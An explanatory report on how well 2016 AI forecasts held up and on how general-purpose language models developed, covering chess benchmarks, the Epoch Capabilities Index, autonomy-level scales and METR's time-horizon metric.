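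The panel found that no "general purpose" AI existed. Each application had taken years of specialised research, and the panel expected large increases in "similarly targeted applications", such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and physical help for elderly people. It saw no imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to soon.

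AI100's *Overview* covered eight areas of city life. It predicted that self-driving vehicles would soon be common and that by 2030 they were likely to have changed transport so much that traffic jams and parking problems would be obsolete. Robots would deliver packages and clean offices, but the cost of reliable hardware would limit them to narrow uses. Machine tutors would spread in schools alongside human teachers, and police would rely heavily on AI for surveillance, fraud detection and predicting crime. AI would soon replace some taxi and truck drivers, but in many fields it would take over tasks before whole jobs.

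A second panel annotated these forecasts in AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). It found that the predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize", though driverless vehicles were operating in selected places. It considered the earlier worries about widespread labour-market disruption premature. Medical uses had spread faster, while public distrust had led to limits on police use of facial recognition. The panel also cited the passage about parking as an example of treating AI as a cure-all.

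The 2016 panel's forecasts run to 2030, so some of them could still come true. The panel was confident about cars and picked transport as its prime example of fast adoption, but transport was one of the areas where progress fell short of expectations.

### A survey of 352 researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, collected forecasts with probabilities, which are easier to score than forecasts without them. In May and June 2016 they contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) replied.

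The researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 particular tasks, several occupations, and everything that human workers do. Each person received only some of the questions, including questions about four of the 32 tasks, so each task was answered by between 24 and 52 people. One group named the years by which an event had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening, and the other gave the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Their median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

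| What machines would be able to do | Median date | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent person with no training in translation | 2024 | task |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | task |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | occupation |
| Work in retail sales | 2031 | occupation |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | task |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | occupation |
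| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | direct question |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2138 | last in a series about occupations |

The researchers expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. This was a much stronger and more specific claim than saying AI would manage "more and more tasks", and most of the predicted dates had arrived by 2026.

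Only one in five researchers replied, so the sample could have been unusual. Respondents had fewer citations on average than those who did not reply (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). But among respondents, neither citations nor seniority was related to when they expected machines to do every task, so these differences probably did not distort the dates much.

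Where researchers had studied mattered far more. Those with first degrees from Asian universities expected machines to do every task within 30 years, and those from North American universities within 74. The two groups' forecasts for truck driving were less than half a year apart. The researchers seem not to have noticed how much they disagreed. AI Impacts, the forecasting project that ran the survey, reports in its fuller account of the results, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), that more than half thought their views on the arrival date differed "not much" from those of the typical AI researcher.

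### Every task in 45 years, every job in 122

The last two rows of the table contradict each other. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the researchers surveyed gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation only within 122 years, which the paper's abstract rounds to 120.

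Some researchers answered directly about HLMI. Others answered about all occupations, but only after considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a job that seemed very hard to automate, the second group gave a much later date. The median answer was 40 years for HLMI, when machines could do every task, but 50 years for automating AI research, which is one of those tasks.

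Asking for a probability instead of a date also changed the answers. Researchers asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of HLMI typically said in 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30 per cent, although a consistent answer would have been 50 per cent. For a date 20 years away, the median answer was 10 per cent when the question was about HLMI and 0.01 per cent when it was about all occupations, a thousandfold difference.

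Most of the researchers probably had no settled view about these distant events and made up an answer when asked. Neither 45 nor 122 years can therefore be treated as "what experts believed", and quoting only one of them is misleading.

The figure of 45 years also depends on how Grace and colleagues combined the answers, though this changes it by only a few years, compared with the 77 years between the two wordings. Counted from 2016, 45 years gives 2061. Levermore (2023), in a review on the AI Impacts website, gives 2056 for the same survey, which is 2016 plus 40 years, the median answer among the people who named a year. That median uses no fitted curves and leaves out the group that gave probabilities. AI Impacts prints the same result as 2057, perhaps because it counted from 2017, when the paper appeared. Grace and colleagues also used 2057 to compare their results with a survey by the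 computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave 2061 and roboticists 2065.

The forecasts for tasks and occupations are not directly comparable. AI Impacts notes that a task should be automated well before a similar-sounding occupation, because the occupation includes many other tasks. The median forecast for proving publishable theorems was 43 years, while the forecast for replacing AI researchers, obtained by the same method, was far longer. The researchers never considered the job of mathematician, so these forecasts do not show that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics.

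### Scoring the 32 tasks

Only the survey's forecasts about tasks could be checked within a few years. Levermore checked them in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The researchers had forecast when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot observe feasibility directly, so Levermore compared the tasks AI had publicly accomplished by February 2023 with the forecasts for February 2022, five and a half years after the survey.

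He judged that AI had accomplished 10 of the 32 tasks, and was 90 per cent confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15. The forecasts implied about 9. A good total can hide errors that cancel out, so he also calculated a Brier score, which compares each probability with what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are both 0.25.

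One of the tasks was to write Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list. The researchers' median forecast was a 10 per cent chance within 3 years and a 50 per cent chance within 10. Levermore used the last probability the forecast had reached, so at five and a half years he counted it as 10 per cent. AI could do the task by then, so the forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, a heavy penalty. The forecast for winning the World Series of Poker had reached 90 per cent by then, and AI had also done that, so it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

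The full score follows from Levermore's published table in the same way.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Accomplished | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50 per cent | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90 per cent | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. More than two thirds of the penalty comes from the six tasks that AI accomplished when the forecast was still 10 per cent. The rounding exaggerates this, because a forecast that had risen to 40 per cent still counted as 10. Even so, the researchers' largest errors were about tasks that AI accomplished earlier than they expected.

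Levermore then tested whether different dates would have scored better. The researchers would have scored 0.26 (0.27 in another part of his post) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that their timing was fairly good, and that this was a slight reason to trust their forecasts for tasks still to come.

The differences are slight, and smaller than Levermore reported. Applying his rounding rule to his published table gives scores of about 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the sooner ones, compared with 0.21 for the researchers' forecasts. Changing one disputed verdict has almost as large an effect. If AI could already write a good school essay in February 2023, which Levermore denied, the researchers' score rises to 0.24, barely better than answering 50 per cent every time.

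The researchers got the overall pace roughly right, but there is little sign that they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore thought there was some, because shuffling their dates at random among the tasks produced a worse score, 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and giving all 32 tasks the same 31 per cent chance would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. Choosing that figure would have required knowing in advance that about 10 tasks would succeed, but not which ones.

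Even that accuracy may be partly luck. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the tasks separately and was at first impressed, since the researchers had been too early on six and too late on six. He became suspicious when he saw that researchers in a 2022 repeat of the survey gave future dates for tasks that AI had already accomplished. Alexander suggests that people tend to put medium-hard problems five to ten years away whenever somebody asks. If so, the 2016 group looked accurate because they happened to be asked at the right time.

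### Ten milestones, ten years on

The next table compares ten of the tasks with the median dates from Grace and colleagues' paper. Levermore's verdicts are from February 2023 and Alexander's are from later that year. Some are still conclusive in October 2026, because a task that AI accomplished before its median date was early and one it had not accomplished by then was late, whatever has happened since.

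| Task | Median date | Levermore | Alexander | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | not done | not done | late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | done | done in 2019 | about on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | not done | not done | late |
| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 at least half the time, working from video of the screen | 2022 | not done | not done | late |
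| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | done | done in 2022 | early |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | done | done in 2021 | early |
| Translate most kinds of text as well as a fluent person with no training in translation | 2024 | not done | not done | date has passed, but both verdicts came before it |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2026 | done | done in 2022 | early |
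| Write a school history essay that earns high marks and passes plagiarism checks | 2026 | not done | done in 2023 | disputed; early if Alexander is right |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | not done | not done | date is far off; the verdicts describe the AI of 2023 |

The verdicts on translation and mathematics are too old to show what AI can do now. They don't establish whether AI met the 2024 date for translation, and they show only that AI had not done by 2023 what the researchers expected in mathematics in 2059.

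The same survey can make the researchers look either prescient or badly wrong about school essays, depending on the details used to judge them. Levermore and Alexander disagreed about whether ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, could write essays that earned high marks. They also used a different date from the one in the table. Researchers who named a year for a 50 per cent chance typically chose 2023, and Alexander praised them for being exactly right. Those who gave probabilities instead typically put the chance by 2026 at only 25 per cent. The paper's median for both groups combined is 2026, so by that measure the researchers were about three years too cautious.

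The verdicts of "done" are also more certain than those of "not done". A public success proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no well-equipped laboratory tried, or that one succeeded and did not announce it. This matters most for Angry Birds, the only task for which Alexander thought the outcome fell outside the researchers' 90 per cent range, because the leading laboratories may have had other priorities. Folding laundry has obvious commercial value, so failure there is better evidence that the task was harder than people thought.

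### Which kinds of task came early?

Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in generating text and writing code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Five of the six tasks that succeeded at a rounded 10 per cent involve language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions that have no definite answer, and explaining a program's moves in a computer game. The sixth was to take a short video of a scene and produce a realistic one from a different angle.

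AI had still not achieved four tasks that experts had given it at least a 50 per cent chance of achieving by then. Three involved games: Angry Birds, StarCraft 2, and beating human novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The fourth was folding laundry.

Experts expected the survey's game milestones to come late, even though programs had already mastered chess, Go and many Atari games. The milestones were harder because they removed advantages that those programs relied on. The original deep Q-network, an early program for Atari games, had trained on hundreds of hours of play, while the survey allowed 20 minutes. Another milestone was beating the best Go players after no more games than a professional plays in a lifetime. DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life.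 StarCraft 2 is also difficult because it is played in real time and much of the opponent's activity is hidden. Practice is limited for folding laundry too, since a robot cannot fold millions of real shirts overnight.

People had already written a great deal of language and code, so systems had plenty of material to practice on. This explanation comes after the fact, however. The researchers knew in 2016 how much text existed, but they apparently underestimated how far a system could get by learning from it.

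The experts also considered each task separately, as if each would need its own system. Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT alone with five of the 32 milestones. By 2026, coding agents could do far more than the Python task required, and their underlying language models could also write essays and answer factual questions. The White House and Stanford reports had likewise described a future of specialised systems. Both reports correctly predicted that AI would do many more things, but not that one system would do so many of them.

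### Why the White House forecast is still open

The council's prediction about "more and more tasks" was almost certain to come true, and it has. Its prediction that general AI would not arrive before October 2036 can't be confirmed until then, though it would fail sooner if a machine clearly met the council's standard for general AI. General-purpose language models already do far more than the narrow AI of 2016, but people dispute whether any of them meets that standard, and the council named no test that could settle the matter.

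Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of how good the forecast was, because nobody knows what probability "very unlikely" stood for. In the survey of the same year, the typical answers for 2036 were 10 per cent for machines that do every task and 0.01 per cent for machines that do every job, and "very unlikely" could describe either figure. If the council meant 5 per cent, its forecast will score (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 if general AI has not arrived by 2036, and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 if it has. But events with a 5 per cent chance happen one time in twenty, so even an arrival before 2036 would not prove that the council's forecast was unreasonable.

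## How did one system come to handle many tasks?

The forecasters of 2016 expected many specialised systems because each new task then required training a new network. Developers later found ways to reuse one trained network for many tasks. They trained it on an enormous range of text, then added further training and software that made its abilities easier to use. These systems can write code, fill in forms and play chess, although they do some of these much better than others.

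### One network for many tasks

The most direct way to build one system for many tasks is to train one network on all of them, as DeepMind did with Gato in 2022. DeepMind turned words, images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into sequences of numbers, and trained the network to predict what came next in each sequence. Gato could then play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks, using the same adjustable numbers for every task. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

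Gato used one network for all its tasks, a real change from AlphaZero, which needed a separate network for each game. But Gato's developers needed demonstrations of every task, and most of the demonstrations came from existing specialised systems. To add another task, they would have had to collect more demonstrations and train the network further.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years before Gato, used a less direct approach that turned out to matter more. Its developers trained a network, which had 175 billion adjustable numbers, only to predict the next piece of text in web pages, books and Wikipedia. Researchers call this stage pretraining. To get a translation, a user typed a few English phrases with their French equivalents, followed by one more English phrase. The most likely continuation was the French for that phrase, so GPT-3 produced it. When the user started with a different pattern,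 the same network answered trivia questions or did small sums.

The network's numbers stayed the same across these tasks. A new task now required only a few lines of typing, instead of a programmer, a set of demonstrations or more training. GPT-3 did many of the tasks badly, but it could attempt tasks that its developers had never considered.

### Why predicting text teaches other skills

By learning to predict text, a language model can pick up skills that nobody programmed. Chess is one example, because written records of games are common on the web. In 2023 the computer scientist Carlini built a chess program by giving a language model the record of the game so far and having it predict the next move.

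During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what came next. Suppose the record of a chess game reaches a position that nobody has played before, with 30 legal moves. The probabilities below are invented, but the penalties are calculated from them.

| What the network has learned | Probability it gives the move actually played | Penalty |
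|---|---|---|
| How people write chess moves (about 2,000 are possible) | 1/2,000 | 7.6 |
| Also where the pieces now stand and how they move | 1/30 | 3.4 |
| Also which moves good players prefer | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Training adjusts the network's numbers to lower the penalty. Memorising old games helps only in the opening, so training favours networks that keep track of the pieces, even though nobody has supplied a board or the rules. Other kinds of text have the same effect. Being able to do sums helps a network predict the last line of a worked example, and knowing French helps it predict the next line of a French novel.

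But roughly tracking where the pieces are already removes much of the penalty, so a network can end up producing moves that look plausible but are illegal. It also learns the moves players tend to make, which are not always the best ones. Carlini's prompt stated that the players were Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2,900 and 2,800, though he thought this made little difference.

### Instructions, checkable problems and tools

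A pretrained network continues documents, which is often not what a user wants. Given a question, it may write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers addressed this with instruction training. They had people write good answers to sample requests and rank several of the network's own answers, then trained the network to produce the kind of answer people ranked highly. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of an instruction-trained network to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

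Instruction training probably added little knowledge, but it let users ask directly for almost any task instead of writing the beginning of a document for the model to continue. This is a large part of why ChatGPT could reach people with no technical background.

Developers next turned to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers and programming exercises with automatic tests. The network writes out its working, a checker marks the final answer, and reinforcement learning makes working that led to correct answers more likely. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games in much the same way. Companies call the resulting systems reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers hoped that the general approach of taking a problem in steps, trying alternatives and catching errors would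 carry over to other tasks.

Like AlphaZero's training, this method needs a score that a computer can calculate. How much it helps with tasks without such a score depends on how well the working habits carry over to them.

Images and tools widened the range of tasks again. A network can convert a photograph or a screenshot into the same kind of internal numbers it uses for words, and process both together. To use a tool, the network writes a command in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the network continues. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, and build a website and then check that it works. By the company's own measurements, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7 per cent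 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tools also make it harder to tell which system's skill a test has measured. A language model that can run the chess engine Stockfish plays superhuman chess, but only because Stockfish chooses the moves.

### How well do language models play chess?

Chess is only a small part of the training data of general language models, so their play without a chess engine shows how well broad training prepares them for a particular task.

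Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, first tested language models against a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games. It could ask for the current position and a list of legal moves, but received no record of earlier moves. It lost a game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid command, or used ten turns of conversation without making a move.

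| Result against a random player | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Most of the models could not reliably finish a game. The rate in the last row includes illegal moves, commands in the wrong format and models that never moved. Only one model, OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, won all its games. Kolasani and colleagues then tested some of the strongest models against a chess engine set to weak levels. At low effort, o3 earned a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the site's average.

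The gap between the two columns suggests that training on checkable problems helped with a game that looks nothing like a mathematics exercise. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies do not publish everything they train on and the reasoning models may have had other advantages.

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a 2023 test by Acher rated GPT-3.5 at about 1,750, far above o3's 758, although o3 was much better at most tasks. The two ratings come from different opponents and scales, but the format probably matters too. A game record like the one Carlini used resembles text that appeared many times in the model's training data, while Kolasani and colleagues showed their models only the current board. They found that small changes in the prompt and the conversation could alter the results considerably, so a language model's chess rating depends partly on how it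 was asked to play.

A model's illegal-move rate also depends on the test. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes an early chess model, based on GPT-2, that lost every game against the weakest version of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts a move as illegal if it breaks the rules or is ambiguous, or if the software cannot find a move in the answer. Kolasani and colleagues let a model look up the legal moves and try again after an error, so the same model could have very different rates in the two tests.

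The first public tournament had stricter rules. Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data science competitions, held it in August 2025 to launch its Game Arena. Eight models played without chess engines or a list of legal moves, and a model that kept trying illegal moves could forfeit the game, as Jacobs reported in *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The Spectator reported that models opened sensibly and then blundered their queens.

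Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena chess table. They also led at Werewolf, a game where players talk to one another to work out who is lying. A single trained system can therefore play both chess and a conversation game, and it can also summarise a report.

*Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives a clearer measure of improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, used a program to generate 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. Models cannot have memorised the answers, because the positions appear nowhere else. The top score was below 40 per cent in December 2025 and had reached 79 per cent by late 2026. Epoch AI revised the test in October 2026 and considers the two versions broadly similar, though not exactly comparable.

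Five human players rated from 1,700 to 2,400 each tried about 20 of the puzzles and got between 40 and 75 per cent right. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, and AI models scored 5.4 points lower on them on average. Allowing for that, the best model is roughly level with the best two players, but 20 puzzles are too few for a precise comparison. One of the two players who got 75 per cent was rated 2,035, while a player rated 2,265 got 50 per cent.

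Puzzle scores can also exaggerate what a model understands. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Tang (2026) trained a network with 25 million adjustable numbers only on positions and their best moves. It solved puzzles better than two chess-trained language models, each more than a hundred times larger. One of the two, C1-4B, later lost all 32 of its games against a range of engines in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026).

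The general models did much better in those games. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned a rating of 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071 on the scale of the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2,730 at fast chess. These ratings aren't directly comparable with o3's 758, because both the scale and the test are different, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain all of it. Leading general models now play respectable chess but are still far weaker than the engines.

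### Queen: a language model with a chess network inside

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton ran these games to test their own system, Queen, which explains its moves in English and plays much better than the general models. Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine.

Leela's network processes the position, and connecting layers pass its internal numbers to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model. At first SmolLM3 could not interpret these numbers, so Bhaskar and colleagues trained the connecting layers with a series of questions, first about which piece stands on a given square, then about which moves are legal, and later about the position after up to eight more moves. They then trained the system on several thousand explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. This produced an early version, PAWN-1, with a rating of 1,782.

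Seven rounds of further training raised the rating to 2,697. In each round, the current version suggested three moves and analysed the position after each one. A second language model combined the three analyses into one explanation. Stockfish's evaluations filtered out bad examples, and the system trained on the rest. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, but Queen also had a stronger engine correcting its work.

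| System | Rating after 32 games | First move not a mistake, in 1,000 tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2,697 | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 81.9% |
| PAWN-1 | 1,782 | 73.9% |
| PAWN-1 without Leela's network | 514 (lost every game) | 9.7% |
| PAWN-1 with Leela's network, but without the question training | 514 (lost every game) | 1.3% |

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reported that removing the engine's network lowered Queen's rating by 2,183 points, from 2,697 to 514. But those two ratings come from different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network only from PAWN-1, because repeating all seven rounds without it would have been expensive. PAWN-1 was rated 1,782 with the network and 514 without it. Nobody knows how strong the finished system would be without the network.

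Even the 514 marks only the bottom of this test rather than measuring playing strength, because under the Elo formula a player who loses every game could have any rating low enough to make that result likely. The puzzles are more informative because they show a difference between the last two rows that the ratings don't.

The comparison shows that PAWN-1's skill depended on Leela's network. The version without it received a written list of the pieces and their squares, went through the same training, and still could not play. But the network was useless until the language model learned to read it. Not every language model needs such a network to play chess, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are far larger than SmolLM3, both played reasonably well without one.

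Queen's rating is based on 32 games, so its margin of error is about 160 points either way by the formula Kolasani and colleagues use. That is too wide to separate Queen from a typical grandmaster, but its lead over Gemini is far larger than chance would explain. The lead is still easy to misread because, as Novaknown points out, Queen has a chess network inside it and the general chatbots don't. Leela's network alone is rated 2,987, so some of its skill is lost in the translation into English.

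Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether Queen merely repeats Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it chose a different move from Leela 538 times. This is evidence of some independence, though choosing differently did little harm in these positions. Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol rated their use of chess ideas 2.76 out of 5 and rated its own explanations 3.61. Sol is not an ideal judge of a comparison that includes its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

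A system can therefore find a good move and give a bad reason for it. Kelly suggests that the Gemini models play in a way that "mirrors human play", and she supports this with the chess concepts in their written reasoning. But those concepts may not have determined the moves.

As a route to broader systems, Queen lies somewhere between narrow and general AI. Bhaskar and colleagues propose using the same combination for robotics and for operating computers, wherever a specialised network already exists, but so far they have tested it only on chess.

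### Measuring breadth with one number

No single test can measure general ability, and individual tests stop being useful as models improve. Epoch AI finds that models typically reach the top scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, within one to three years. After that, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

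For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's capability to its expected score. A standard way to write such a curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the Elo formula in another form, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. If D is 145 and s is 0.2, a model with a capability of 135 should score 12 per cent, one at 145 should score 50 per cent, and one at 155 should score 88 per cent. Models at 165 and 175 should both score above 98 per cent, so separating them requires a harder benchmark.

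Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with the models' capabilities, rather than setting it by hand. It does this using models that have taken several of the same tests. If many models do well on one benchmark and poorly on another, the second gets a higher difficulty estimate. These overlaps let Epoch AI compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no useful test in common. Each model needs results from at least four benchmarks.

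Epoch AI chose the scale's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

GPT-4 scored about 126 when it appeared in March 2023 and, according to Epoch AI, held the top score for roughly a year, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 reached about 143 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The highest score on Epoch AI's more recent list is 173, about 47 points above GPT-4's. That gap is more than twice the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

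Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning training have gained only 6 a year. This fits the idea that training on checkable problems improved many abilities at once. But in another analysis, Epoch AI dates the faster growth to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Many benchmarks also consist of the same kind of checkable problem, so the index may overstate how broadly this training improves abilities.

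A single index score can also hide large differences between models. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of test results, gives that model an index score of 152 and an OpenAI model of October 2025 a score of 151. But on the chess puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 got 14 per cent and the OpenAI model got 48 per cent. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, they got 5 and 20 per cent respectively. Claude presumably scored higher on other tests. The individual scores are far more useful than the index to someone choosing a model for mathematics problems.

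Epoch AI acknowledges other weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is, and a highly specialised model can score low despite excelling in its own field. The index also uses only results that can be expressed as a score between 0 and 1, so it covers little open-ended work on which competent people disagree, although such work is a large part of what employers might want from a general system.

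### What systems can do and where firms use them

The index covers what individual systems can do, but not how widely people use them. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. More than three quarters of firms were still not using AI, although one model could already write code, answer customers and check contracts.

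Figures from before late 2025 do not belong on the same graph because the bureau changed its question. Until then, it asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and about one in ten said yes. The newer question covers any business function, including accounts, marketing and recruitment. Joining the two series makes use appear to have almost doubled within weeks, but most of that jump came from the new wording. Only the rise from 18 to 22 per cent is based on answers to the same question.

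Even that rise measures only how many firms use AI, not how much they do with it. A firm counts the same whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or software agents handle most of its orders. The share could stay the same for a year while the amount of work firms give to AI grew several times over.

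## How is autonomy measured, and how fast has it grown?

How much work people hand over to an AI system depends on what it can do alone and what they allow it to do. A coding agent may be able to fix a bug without help, but the bank using it may require a person to approve every change. Another user may leave a much weaker agent running all night. Researchers measure agents' capability mainly by the length of the tasks they complete, and describe what people permit using scales of autonomy levels and records of use. By these measures, autonomy in software work has grown very quickly since 2023. Autonomous driving started earlier and has spread much more slowly.

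### Levels for cars and for software agents

Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best known today is J3016, the driving automation scale from the engineering society SAE International. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels for software agents, each named after the role left to the user.

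| Level | Cars (SAE J3016) | Software agents (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person drives; the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency | no such level |
| 1 | The car either steers or controls its speed | Operator: the user directs every action |
| 2 | The car does both, and the driver watches the road throughout | Collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any point |
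| 3 | The car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over on request | Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | The car drives itself in certain conditions and needs nobody ready to take over | Approver: the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission |
| 5 | The car drives itself wherever a person could | Observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off, and nothing else |

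The level numbers in the two columns do not correspond. A level 3 car is most like a level 4 agent, since both work alone until something goes wrong and then need a person to step in. In both cases, that person may not be paying attention. A driver who has had nothing to do for an hour is poorly prepared to take the wheel within seconds, and a user who has approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of their level 4, where they place the coding agent Devin.

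SAE's scale also accounts for scope. Cars at levels 4 and 5 both drive without help, but a level 4 car does so only in certain places or weather. The agent scale has no such condition, so a narrow system can reach its top level. Feng and colleagues' examples of level 5 are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs machine learning experiments and writes them up. But according to *Defining AI Agents*, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. On one of the scales in that survey, the top level requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight, which a Minecraft player cannot do. The disagreement is mostly about whether "full autonomy" should also require wide scope.

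The names of the levels also cause confusion. Morris and colleagues named theirs after the AI's role, so their "consultant" is a model that gives advice when asked. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, whom the agent asks for advice. The same word marks fairly low autonomy on the first scale and fairly high autonomy on the second.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its abilities. A developer could build the same language model into a product that requires approval at every step or into one that never requires it. A buyer who knows the level can tell how much supervision to expect, but not how often the agent will succeed.

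### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the capability side of autonomy by time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced this metric. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

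METR starts with tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because two is the square root of 1 × 4. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours, so the geometric mean reduces the influence of a single slow attempt. METR estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable timings.

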